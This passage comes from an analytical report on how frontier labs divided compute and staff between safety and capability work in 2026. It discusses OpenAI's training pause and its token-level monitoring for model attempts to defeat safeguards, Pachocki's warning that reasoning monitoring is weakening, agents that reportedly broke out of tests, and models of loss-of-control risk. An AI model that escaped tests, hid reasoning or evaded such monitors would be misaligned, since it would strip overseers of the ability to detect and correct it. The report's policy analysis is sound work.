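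Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. That milestone is more demanding than the automated coder. A lab that reached it would choose AI alone over the world's best human research team without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given AI less than a 4 percent chance of speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. They warned that they had published quickly and that their modelling might contain errors.

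A more sceptical forecaster might give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050. We can apply the now-or-later rule to all these dates to test whether to spend now or wait. The last column shows how fast the productivity of safety research would have to grow for waiting until each date to break even.

| Forecast | Wait until | Chance the system arrives first | Productivity needed (k) | Growth needed per year |
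|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | End of 2027 | Over 50% | Over 2 | Over 80% |
| OpenAI's target, at even odds | March 2028 | 50% | 2 | About 70% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2030 | 60% | 2.5 | About 30% |
| The invented sceptic | 2050 | 40% | 1.7 | About 2% |

The even odds for OpenAI's target are also an assumption, and the table treats each milestone as the critical system, which is doubtful for the automated coder. But the differences between rows are large enough to remain if these assumptions change. Under the timelines in the first two rows, a lab should do most of its research now unless it expects AI to make that research much more productive almost immediately. Such a rapid gain is plausible for research on failures that can be scored automatically, but less so for research on open-ended questions.

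Under the assumptions in the last row, research productivity will almost certainly grow faster than 2 percent a year, so most work on distant systems should wait. It would still make sense to spend now on training researchers and on work with many stages. A lab would also need containment, because agents broke out of tests in 2026 and the case for preventing that doesn't depend on an AGI forecast.

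People disagree about timelines partly because they are looking at data from different companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and finds that it completes far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finished 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predict. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures in the same detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right, because agents can struggle with long, messy tasks and still speed up the research that improves the next model.

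thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He rejects plans that need more time than this, but also plans that fail if the crucial events come later. A lab that took his advice would put more chips into safety at once without closing its slower projects.

### Faster safety work or a faster race

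A lab that comes to believe timelines are short may conclude that it has to finish its safety research sooner, and also that it has to build stronger models before its rivals do. Both take chips, so the lab has to decide how to divide them.

In one essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave reasons both to speed up and to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes his view that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems". Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn calls the argument circular. A lab could reconcile the two positions by training only models it could monitor and using them for defence, but Pachocki expects monitoring to become less reliable.

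The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a different compromise in a working paper (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die without the medical advances it might bring. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. A lab that followed this course might spend little on safety at first and a great deal during the pause, so for years it would look to outsiders as if it didn't care about safety. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A lab under competitive pressure might also skip the pause altogether.

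### Amodei's limit on compute purchases

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he was about 90 percent confident of getting what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one to three. Patel replied that if Anthropic's leaders really expect powerful AI that soon, they might be expected to buy every chip they can, and asked why the company was buying compute more cautiously than its competitors.

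Amodei answered that he was much less sure when the revenue would arrive. Customers need time to approve a new system and fit it into their work, and a drug that AI invents still has to be tested in trials and manufactured. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five. But a lab must reserve data centres a year or two in advance.

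Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, after growing roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year in anticipation of that growth and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold would be enough to ruin it. So even a lab that was 80 percent sure of the faster growth would run a 20 percent risk of bankruptcy if it bought that much compute.

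Patel wasn't fully convinced. He said a country of geniuses could start its own companies or work on better AI, so a lab wouldn't have to wait for slow customers. He thought Amodei's purchases were also consistent with expecting trillions of dollars of value only in ten years. Amodei rejected that timeline and replied that compute was tripling each year, which put the whole industry on course to spend trillions a year by 2028 or 2029. His account is plausible for a company that can go bankrupt, but it also lets him defend nearly any level of spending below the maximum, so the interview can't show that his timelines are sincere.

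He also explained why a lab doesn't fully control how it divides its chips. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for customers and half for research. If demand is lower than expected, research gets the spare chips and the company loses money. If demand is higher, customers take chips from research and the company makes a larger profit.

Safety research can lose compute in the same way. Suppose it gets 6 percent of the research half, or $3 billion. If serving customers takes $60 billion of compute instead of $50 billion, research falls to $40 billion, and safety's share, still 6 percent, falls to $2.4 billion. Safety has then lost a fifth of its compute, although nobody at the company has changed their mind about timelines or danger.

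### Reading beliefs from a budget

A lab's safety budget is ambiguous evidence of its managers' timelines. A low budget can come from long timelines, doubts about the danger, short timelines combined with a decision to race, or a plan to let AI do the alignment research later. Managers may also think their safety researchers can't use more chips, or they may have underestimated customer demand and have little compute to spare. A high budget is ambiguous too, because monitoring grows with the number of agents in use, whatever the managers expect in 2030.

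Purchases of compute mostly reflect how much revenue a lab expects and how much risk its investors will accept. A lab could use chips ordered for 2029 to serve customers even if AGI were decades away, and a small order may only mean that the lab fears bankruptcy.

A lab's budget is more informative when compared with what its leaders say. Suppose they claim that AI will probably automate research within two years, that safety matters more to them than sales, that their researchers could use more chips, and that research done now is worth more than research done later. If they then give safety 1 percent of research compute when they could give it more, at least one of those claims is false. A board or regulator would then have good reason to ask which one.

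Changes in a lab's budget can reveal more about its expectations than the budget's size. If a lab shifted chips to safety in the month after METR's report, while customer demand and the rules stayed the same, its managers had probably changed their expectations. Project length is also a clue, since a lab that starts a three-year training programme for safety researchers presumably expects human researchers to matter when it ends. Outsiders need dated records of the lab's spending and plans to use either clue.

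## What happens when a lab moves compute and staff to safety

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a dated record of the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company restricted its own training. The record shows where some of the affected chips went.

The restrictions began on 20 July. OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training, brought it back with tighter limits, and reviewed the blocked jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while staff tested its research systems for weaknesses. On 7 August, early evidence suggested Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. From then on, Astra could run only in more secure environments.

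On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never paused any part of its development over safety before. The decision to pause wasn't entirely voluntary, because OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level.

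OpenAI had few environments that met the new standard, so it moved safety and alignment jobs into them first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of other Astra and hacking-related jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

But the pause was narrow. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Astra launched on 3 September. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, the month the company announced the pause. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't quantify either.

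### A fifth of what OpenAI monitors

The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's new monitoring uses chips for as long as the models run. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models, which check its reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't rule out a serious problem within another 30, they are supposed to pause the run. An agent could carry on for about an hour after being flagged, while Anthropic's screen is meant to block a dangerous action before it happens.

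The overhead of roughly 20 percent varies a lot between workloads, according to OpenAI. Much of it probably depends on how often the detectors flag a run. In an invented example, the detectors add 2 percent to the compute used by every run, and investigating a run takes three times as much compute as the run itself. If the detectors flag 6 percent of runs, the investigations add 18 percent, for a total overhead of 20 percent. If better detectors flag only 3 percent, the total falls to 11 percent. Research on monitoring could therefore save as much compute as it uses.

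The share of OpenAI's total resources that "20 percent" represents depends on how much of the lab's compute goes to inference that it monitors. Many people will take the figure to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI has. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* gave 20 percent as the share of their resources that AI companies devote to alignment, and the article itself corrected this.

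| Share of the lab's compute doing monitored inference | Share that monitoring takes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 83% | 17% |

The last row is the maximum. At this rate, monitoring takes one chip for every five doing the work being monitored, so even a lab that monitored everything would use only a sixth of its compute for monitoring.

The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its compute it monitors. The monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and any inference in which Astra uses tools. Before August, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs. The monitored share will probably grow as stronger models replace weaker ones in its research. A spokesperson said that the cost of monitoring came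 from internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass it on to customers.

According to a second-hand report, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, gave a larger figure, putting the shift of compute to safety at 5 to 10 percent. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include that figure. If he meant 5 to 10 percent of all compute, that would be about 87,000 to 174,000 of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, several times the most natural reading of its 2023 pledge. But monitoring alone would account for all of it if OpenAI monitored between a quarter and a half of its compute, so the figure is weak evidence that alignment research gained anything.

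### Where Astra's chips went

OpenAI's September record is more useful because it shows how chips moved from one use to another. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The number running it on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

OpenAI gave only percentages, but they are enough to work out how the chips divided. Call Astra's chips before the restriction A and the other models' chips B. The increase was 0.172 × B and the fall was 0.592 × A, so

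0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes B about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the chips in these workloads.

| Per 100 chips in use before | Before 7 August | In the week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

For every 100 chips in use, Astra lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so total use fell by about 2 percent. This matches the account of OpenAI's staff, who said they had found other work for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

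The restriction appears to have kept a possibly dangerous model out of environments that weren't secure enough for it, as intended. It did little to slow the research as a whole. If a chip used on other models contributes 80 percent as much to research as a chip used on Astra, total research output would fall by about 6 percent, which is more than the drop in chips but far less than Astra's 59 percent drop.

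The restriction also didn't reserve any chips for safety. When managers rule out one use of a chip without choosing another, the chip goes to whichever team has an experiment ready, and at a frontier lab most of those teams work on capabilities. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" and that discussions about pace should also cover how best to use restricted compute. A lab that wanted the 15 chips to go to alignment would have to assign them in advance and have safety projects ready to start that week, with people to run them.

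The record covers only one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, so it leaves out pretraining and customer use. OpenAI's compute was growing, so use by other models might have risen anyway. According to a footnote, most of Astra's compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures. Some of the chips moved off Astra in the following week may therefore have been doing safety work, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the chips on other models were used for. The restriction could have reduced safety's share of compute for a time, although OpenAI was moving safety jobs to the secure environments first.

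### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

Pachocki called for slower scaling in an essay, "An Alien Mind", published on the same day as these figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* contrasted his appeal with the substitution data and noted that the compute had found "somewhere else to go".

Pachocki's main reason was that monitoring is getting less reliable. Labs have tried to leave a model's private reasoning unsupervised, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. He wrote that models now mix this reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise. The other causes he named match what OpenAI had found in Astra's tests. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly determine how fast AI can progress. If he is right, OpenAI's 20 percent overhead will provide less protection with each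 generation, and the lab will have to increase that overhead or scale more slowly.

Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards on every lab, and he wants labs to slow down voluntarily until those standards exist. The substitution data show that a lab can restrict its most worrying model and still keep nearly all its chips busy. That doesn't make slowdowns pointless, but a slowdown in scaling would have to cover the lab's other models too.

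### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic didn't join OpenAI's pause in August. It said its safeguards, described in a 186-page risk report, made a pause unnecessary. It reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety work that month, but this number is unconfirmed.

By the autumn, Anthropic had changed its position. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the start of pretraining from November to January. He wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

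Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Most of the first group came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, which make models stronger and serve them to customers, so the transfer probably slowed that work as well as adding to safety work.

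The addition could be large compared with the existing safety staff. In March, Glass.ai counted 119 safety workers at Anthropic, but Anthropic said that count was far too low. If the true number was 360 and the two moves added 140, safety labour would rise by 39 percent. Under the earlier production function, with its labour exponent of 0.7, output would rise by about 26 percent with no extra compute. The increase would be smaller at first because pretraining engineers would have to learn the new job.

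But much of this work is security rather than alignment research. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also writing software to replace other companies' products. This security work needs many engineers but may need few chips. It could make model theft much less likely without teaching anyone how to align a stronger model. Other parts of the plan are closer to alignment, such as improving pretraining data and checking, before adopting a new algorithm, whether it would make a model harder to monitor.

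The delay frees the chips Anthropic had set aside for pretraining. If OpenAI's experience is a guide, most of them will go to other experiments or to customers unless managers assign them to safety. Methods researchers develop during the wait may also improve the January run. In that case, the next model would arrive less than six weeks late or be a better model.

### Two weeks without the newest model

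Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab.

A 14-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous one. Suppose the new model makes capability research g times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, the lab completes work that would have taken w/g days with the new model, so

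days lost = w × (1 − 1/g)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (g = 1.1) | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 50% faster (g = 1.5) | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast (g = 2) | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

At present the rule probably delays Anthropic by a few days per model at most. The delay would be much longer if each model greatly accelerated work on the next, which is also when a delay would be most valuable. The rule also lets safety researchers use the newest model two weeks before capability researchers can, which is an advantage if the safety researchers have enough chips to run it.

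The difficulty is that Anthropic itself would decide how to classify any project that helps both safety and capability. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer who uses Anthropic's products, points out that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs involved the new model. Amodei wrote in the same announcement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

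### How much the labs gave up

The same objection applies to the six weeks. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see training start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead.

One good reason to believe the delay is real is that Anthropic disclosed it in its S-1, the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there could have exposed the company to legal action, so even TechTrenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic said in the filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month, and it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. TechTrenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership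 afterwards, but a costly safety measure can be both a risk and a sign of leadership.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement. TechTrenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay had also been public for five weeks by then. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

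Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up almost half of it. Anthropic kept selling its products during the delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. However, it was holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improved. The delay will therefore mainly affect later products, and nobody can measure that effect yet.

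Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Altman said he would be willing to tell investors that OpenAI had to act "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Acting on that could be expensive, because OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and is preparing to list its shares.

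Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, but argued that a pause should last until the lab meets a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. By that test, Anthropic's "at least six weeks" is better than a fixed date, provided somebody outside the company can see the standard. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine. He expected its duration to depend on market pressure and on how hard it turned out to be to verify alignment.

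Both labs have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would let them check start dates and usage logs. thezvi reports that the labs are admitting evaluators but not giving them all the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

### The researchers who left OpenAI

While the labs were moving people into safety, OpenAI was also losing safety staff. By August, the head of ethics and several senior alignment staff had left its safety teams. On 8 October, three more researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about being fired the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, as KJZZ reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

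Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which reviewed the agents' behaviour in that case. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR and gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he thinks the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking any intellectual property.

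OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced in full. It also agreed with the three researchers that labs must preserve their ability to monitor models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't give more detail about what the researchers had done.

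Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to withdraw from outside review, especially by METR. OpenAI's agreements with four independent assessors in November are evidence against a general withdrawal.

Three people are few compared with the more than 100 Anthropic moved, but they had knowledge that a headcount doesn't measure. A new transfer can't quickly replace the person who guided METR through OpenAI's records. All three believe the firings have made other employees afraid to speak. If so, the firings could also weaken the monitoring system, because its last step relies on staff being willing to stop an expensive training run when they aren't sure an alarm is false.

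David Robinson, who resigned around the same time, led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wants labs to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

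Robinson told The Ezra Klein Show, in remarks that thezvi quoted, that alignment is a scientific problem and "we don't know how" to solve it. He doesn't think a lack of resources explains the failure to solve it. If he is right, the engineers and chips that labs moved in 2026 can improve containment and monitoring fairly quickly, but alignment may advance little until someone has a better idea. Hiring the safety engineers he has in mind would take hardly any compute.

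## Which use should give up compute, and whether a share can be enforced

A lab that gives safety more chips has to take them from customers or from capability research. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly interrupted training in 2026 and kept serving customers. In a working paper from November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which source harms customers less for the same gain in safety. In this model, a regulator decides how a single lab divides its compute, whereas his model of racing labs had three competitors.

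The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Gan again follows the "takeoff period", which runs from the automated coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. With these shares, the period lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share means a growing number of chips.

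### How the model works

The pace of capability research depends on how much compute it gets and on how well the lab's current AI does research:

pace = research ability of the current AI × √(research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, each extra chip adds less than the one before. Suppose the lab wants to raise safety's share from 5 to 10 percent. If the five points come from capability research, that share falls from 50 to 45 percent and the pace drops to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its former value. The lab finishes about 18 days late. The delay would be nearly a month if compute weren't growing, but because it is, the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. If the five points come from customer use instead, every new capability arrives on its original date.

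Customers lose something whether the compute comes from their share or from research. Gan values their service at the square root of compute times model quality, so cutting their share from 45 to 40 percent lowers that value by about 6 percent for as long as the takeoff lasts. If the chips come from research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for each better model.

The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI, and it has two parts. State risk builds up with every month the lab spends at a given level of capability, since the models then have more opportunities to act against their developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model at all, however slowly the lab does it. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

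danger per month = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

In Gan's main scenario, a lab that gives safety 5 percent of its compute learns enough in eight months to halve the remaining danger. With 10 percent, it needs a little under seven months. The improvement is small because Gan assumes that half of the learning, such as lessons from models already in use, needs no dedicated compute, and that extra compute has diminishing returns for the other half.

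The regulator wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or roughly two months' worth. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake a slower lab. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent within these limits, leaving customers with 35.2 percent.

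### Customers or capability research

Taking chips from research rather than from customers improves safety, because the delay gives knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level is reached. Starting from that 14.8 percent, one more point of compute lowers the danger by 25 percent more if it comes from research than from customers, even after counting the longer exposure.

But the delay also postpones any extra compute customers get when the lab finishes. The lab then no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use all of it, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, and they lose a month of much better service for every month of delay. If the freed chips can't serve them, perhaps because the lab built them for training, their share stays at 45 percent and they lose little by waiting. The table converts Gan's results into percentages.

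| Where one more point of compute comes from | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost | Fall for each 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Research, if customers later get 95% of compute | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Research, if customers later stay at 45% | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Safety compute is better taken from customers if they would get more than 63.5 percent of compute after the finish, and from capability research if they would get less. At exactly 63.5 percent, the two sources are equally good.

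Anthropic's statements to investors support both possibilities. According to Gan, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that chips could move to customers quickly. It also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

The threshold changes a lot when Gan varies his assumptions one at a time. Since safety keeps 5 percent of compute in most of these cases, a threshold above 95 percent usually means that taking compute from research loses less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use.

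| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Pace rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly | 42.9% |
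| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster | 239.9% |

Nobody knows most of these inputs well enough to use 63.5 percent as a rule for a real lab. The last two rows matter most, and they depend on how Gan chooses to value services. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to token prices would imply an even faster loss of value than in the last row, which would favour cutting research. But customers may find more uses for cheap compute over several years than they do in a few months.

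The direction of the budget row is easier to trust. Taking the first few chips from customers hurts them little, but each further chip hurts them more because they have fewer left. A small safety programme can therefore take most of its chips from customers, while a very large one should also slow research.

### Why safety spending should come early

In the model, the best plans vary safety's share over time. The best two-stage plan gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for about the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, and takes all the extra compute from customers. Customers lose as much in total as they would if safety had a constant 14.8 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is 52.1 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

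Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger because most of the danger comes late. By Gan's formulas, a lab at full speed has faced only about 12 percent of the total danger by month 12, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months. Diverting compute early also takes less away from customers. By month 12, the lab has four times as much compute as at the start and much better models to run on it, so a tenth of its compute is worth far more to customers than it was in the first month.

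Part of this advantage depends on the main scenario's assumption that safety researchers learn as much from a given share of compute when the lab has 100,000 chips as when it has 400,000. They may learn more with 400,000, in which case the growth of compute is a weaker reason to devote compute to safety early, though most of the danger still comes late.

Waiting could also be better if improvements in AI make safety research much more productive. That productivity would have to grow more than about threefold during the takeoff to justify increasing safety's share of compute relative to customers' share, and even that might not be enough. The argument for starting early is therefore strongest for open-ended questions, where AI agents have done badly so far.

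### Where the fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from

A more flexible plan, which can change the shares at 11 milestones, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. Both numbers follow from assumed risks. The 75 percent is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 that gave it "for the sake of example". Gan's race model used the same figure.

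If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14 percent, and if the risk is 5 percent, the plan lowers it to 2.6 percent. The best source of compute is the same in all three cases because it depends on proportions.

The estimated benefit of safety compute also rests on a guess, which was made about a different policy. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety reviews could bring the risk down from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, then works out how productive safety research must be for a pause to help that much. The best plan funded by customers would end at a risk of 58 percent if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

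The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends, perhaps because an AI that surpasses every expert and is still under control can help align its successors. In one variant, the danger continues at the rate it has reached and declines only as knowledge grows. In that case, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent leaves a chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

Rivals also affect Gan's regulator only through the 12-month deadline. In race models such as that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors respond to what a lab does. Taking chips from customers looks safer to a lab in such a race because it can still develop capabilities on time, but losing revenue could weaken it in later years.

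### What Anthropic's accounts show

Gan applies his rule to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He concludes that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In his model, when capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from research gives up less than taking it from customers, no matter how much customers can use later. He therefore suggests that Anthropic get extra safety compute by slowing capability research.

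The 73 percent is correct. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports from the filing that all compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion and that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives the same total. Serving paying customers therefore made up at most 27 percent of the spending. Gan's figure for all of 2025, at most 38 percent, is also close to Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 40 percent.

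But the 73 percent isn't all capability research. An estimate in Tom's Hardware puts free use of Claude at up to $640 million, or 7 percent. That leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's internal use. If 6 percent of that went to safety, as in the week Anthropic measured in July, about 62 percent remains, just below Gan's 64. If free users took almost nothing, the figure would be about 69 percent. Some of the internal use presumably wasn't for research, which would lower both figures. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64 percent, so we can't tell from the accounts which source is cheaper.

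Another part of the filing better supports his conclusion. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned $6.84 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers, up from $1.14 a year earlier. Taking compute from customers therefore costs the company much more revenue than it used to, although the customers it turns away would probably pay less than average.

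Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute more than the revenue it could earn from the same chips. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic more than the public. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would value some of the research less than Anthropic does.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project wants the government to set the division directly. It suggests that a lab give at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Safety would get at least five sixths of the compute not used for customers, far more than the third of research budgets that Bengio and his co-authors asked for.

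A lab that divided its compute as Anthropic did in early 2026 would have to multiply the share for paying customers by at least 2.6 and the share for safety by about six. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, but nobody has shown that customers would immediately use that much more compute. Leaving chips idle would slow capability research without helping anyone.

Gan's equation suggests that cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would slow it to roughly 32 percent of its former pace. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, and assumes that this would help as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research. That would raise the pace to 45 percent, and the lab would finish about ten months late. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, so a ten-month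 delay would use up most of the lead.

The group would start strict limits at roughly the automated coder stage. Its members disagree about whether strict limits should start sooner, but all favour trying moderate limits now.

The AI Futures Project also sees problems with its own proposal. Constant shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the group would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and stronger AI can help with alignment. This preference conflicts with Gan's results, in which the best plans cut research mostly at the start if the regulator can impose large losses on customers. The two disagree largely because Gan's main scenario keeps the productivity of safety research constant, while the AI Futures Project expects better AI to raise it.

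The group would prefer a rule that limits risk instead of compute. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the lab to keep that risk below a ceiling, for example 1 percent a month. A lab could then choose the cheapest way to become safer, such as withdrawing one misbehaving model.

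But a monthly ceiling doesn't limit total risk. Three labs that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would create about a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. If the rule stretched the same work to 30 months, the chance would rise to about 60 percent. The assessors would also have to estimate risks that nobody has measured, under pressure from companies that want low estimates. The AI Futures Project accepts that the rule would be easier for a hostile government to abuse than a compute share, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

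### Moving resources after a danger threshold

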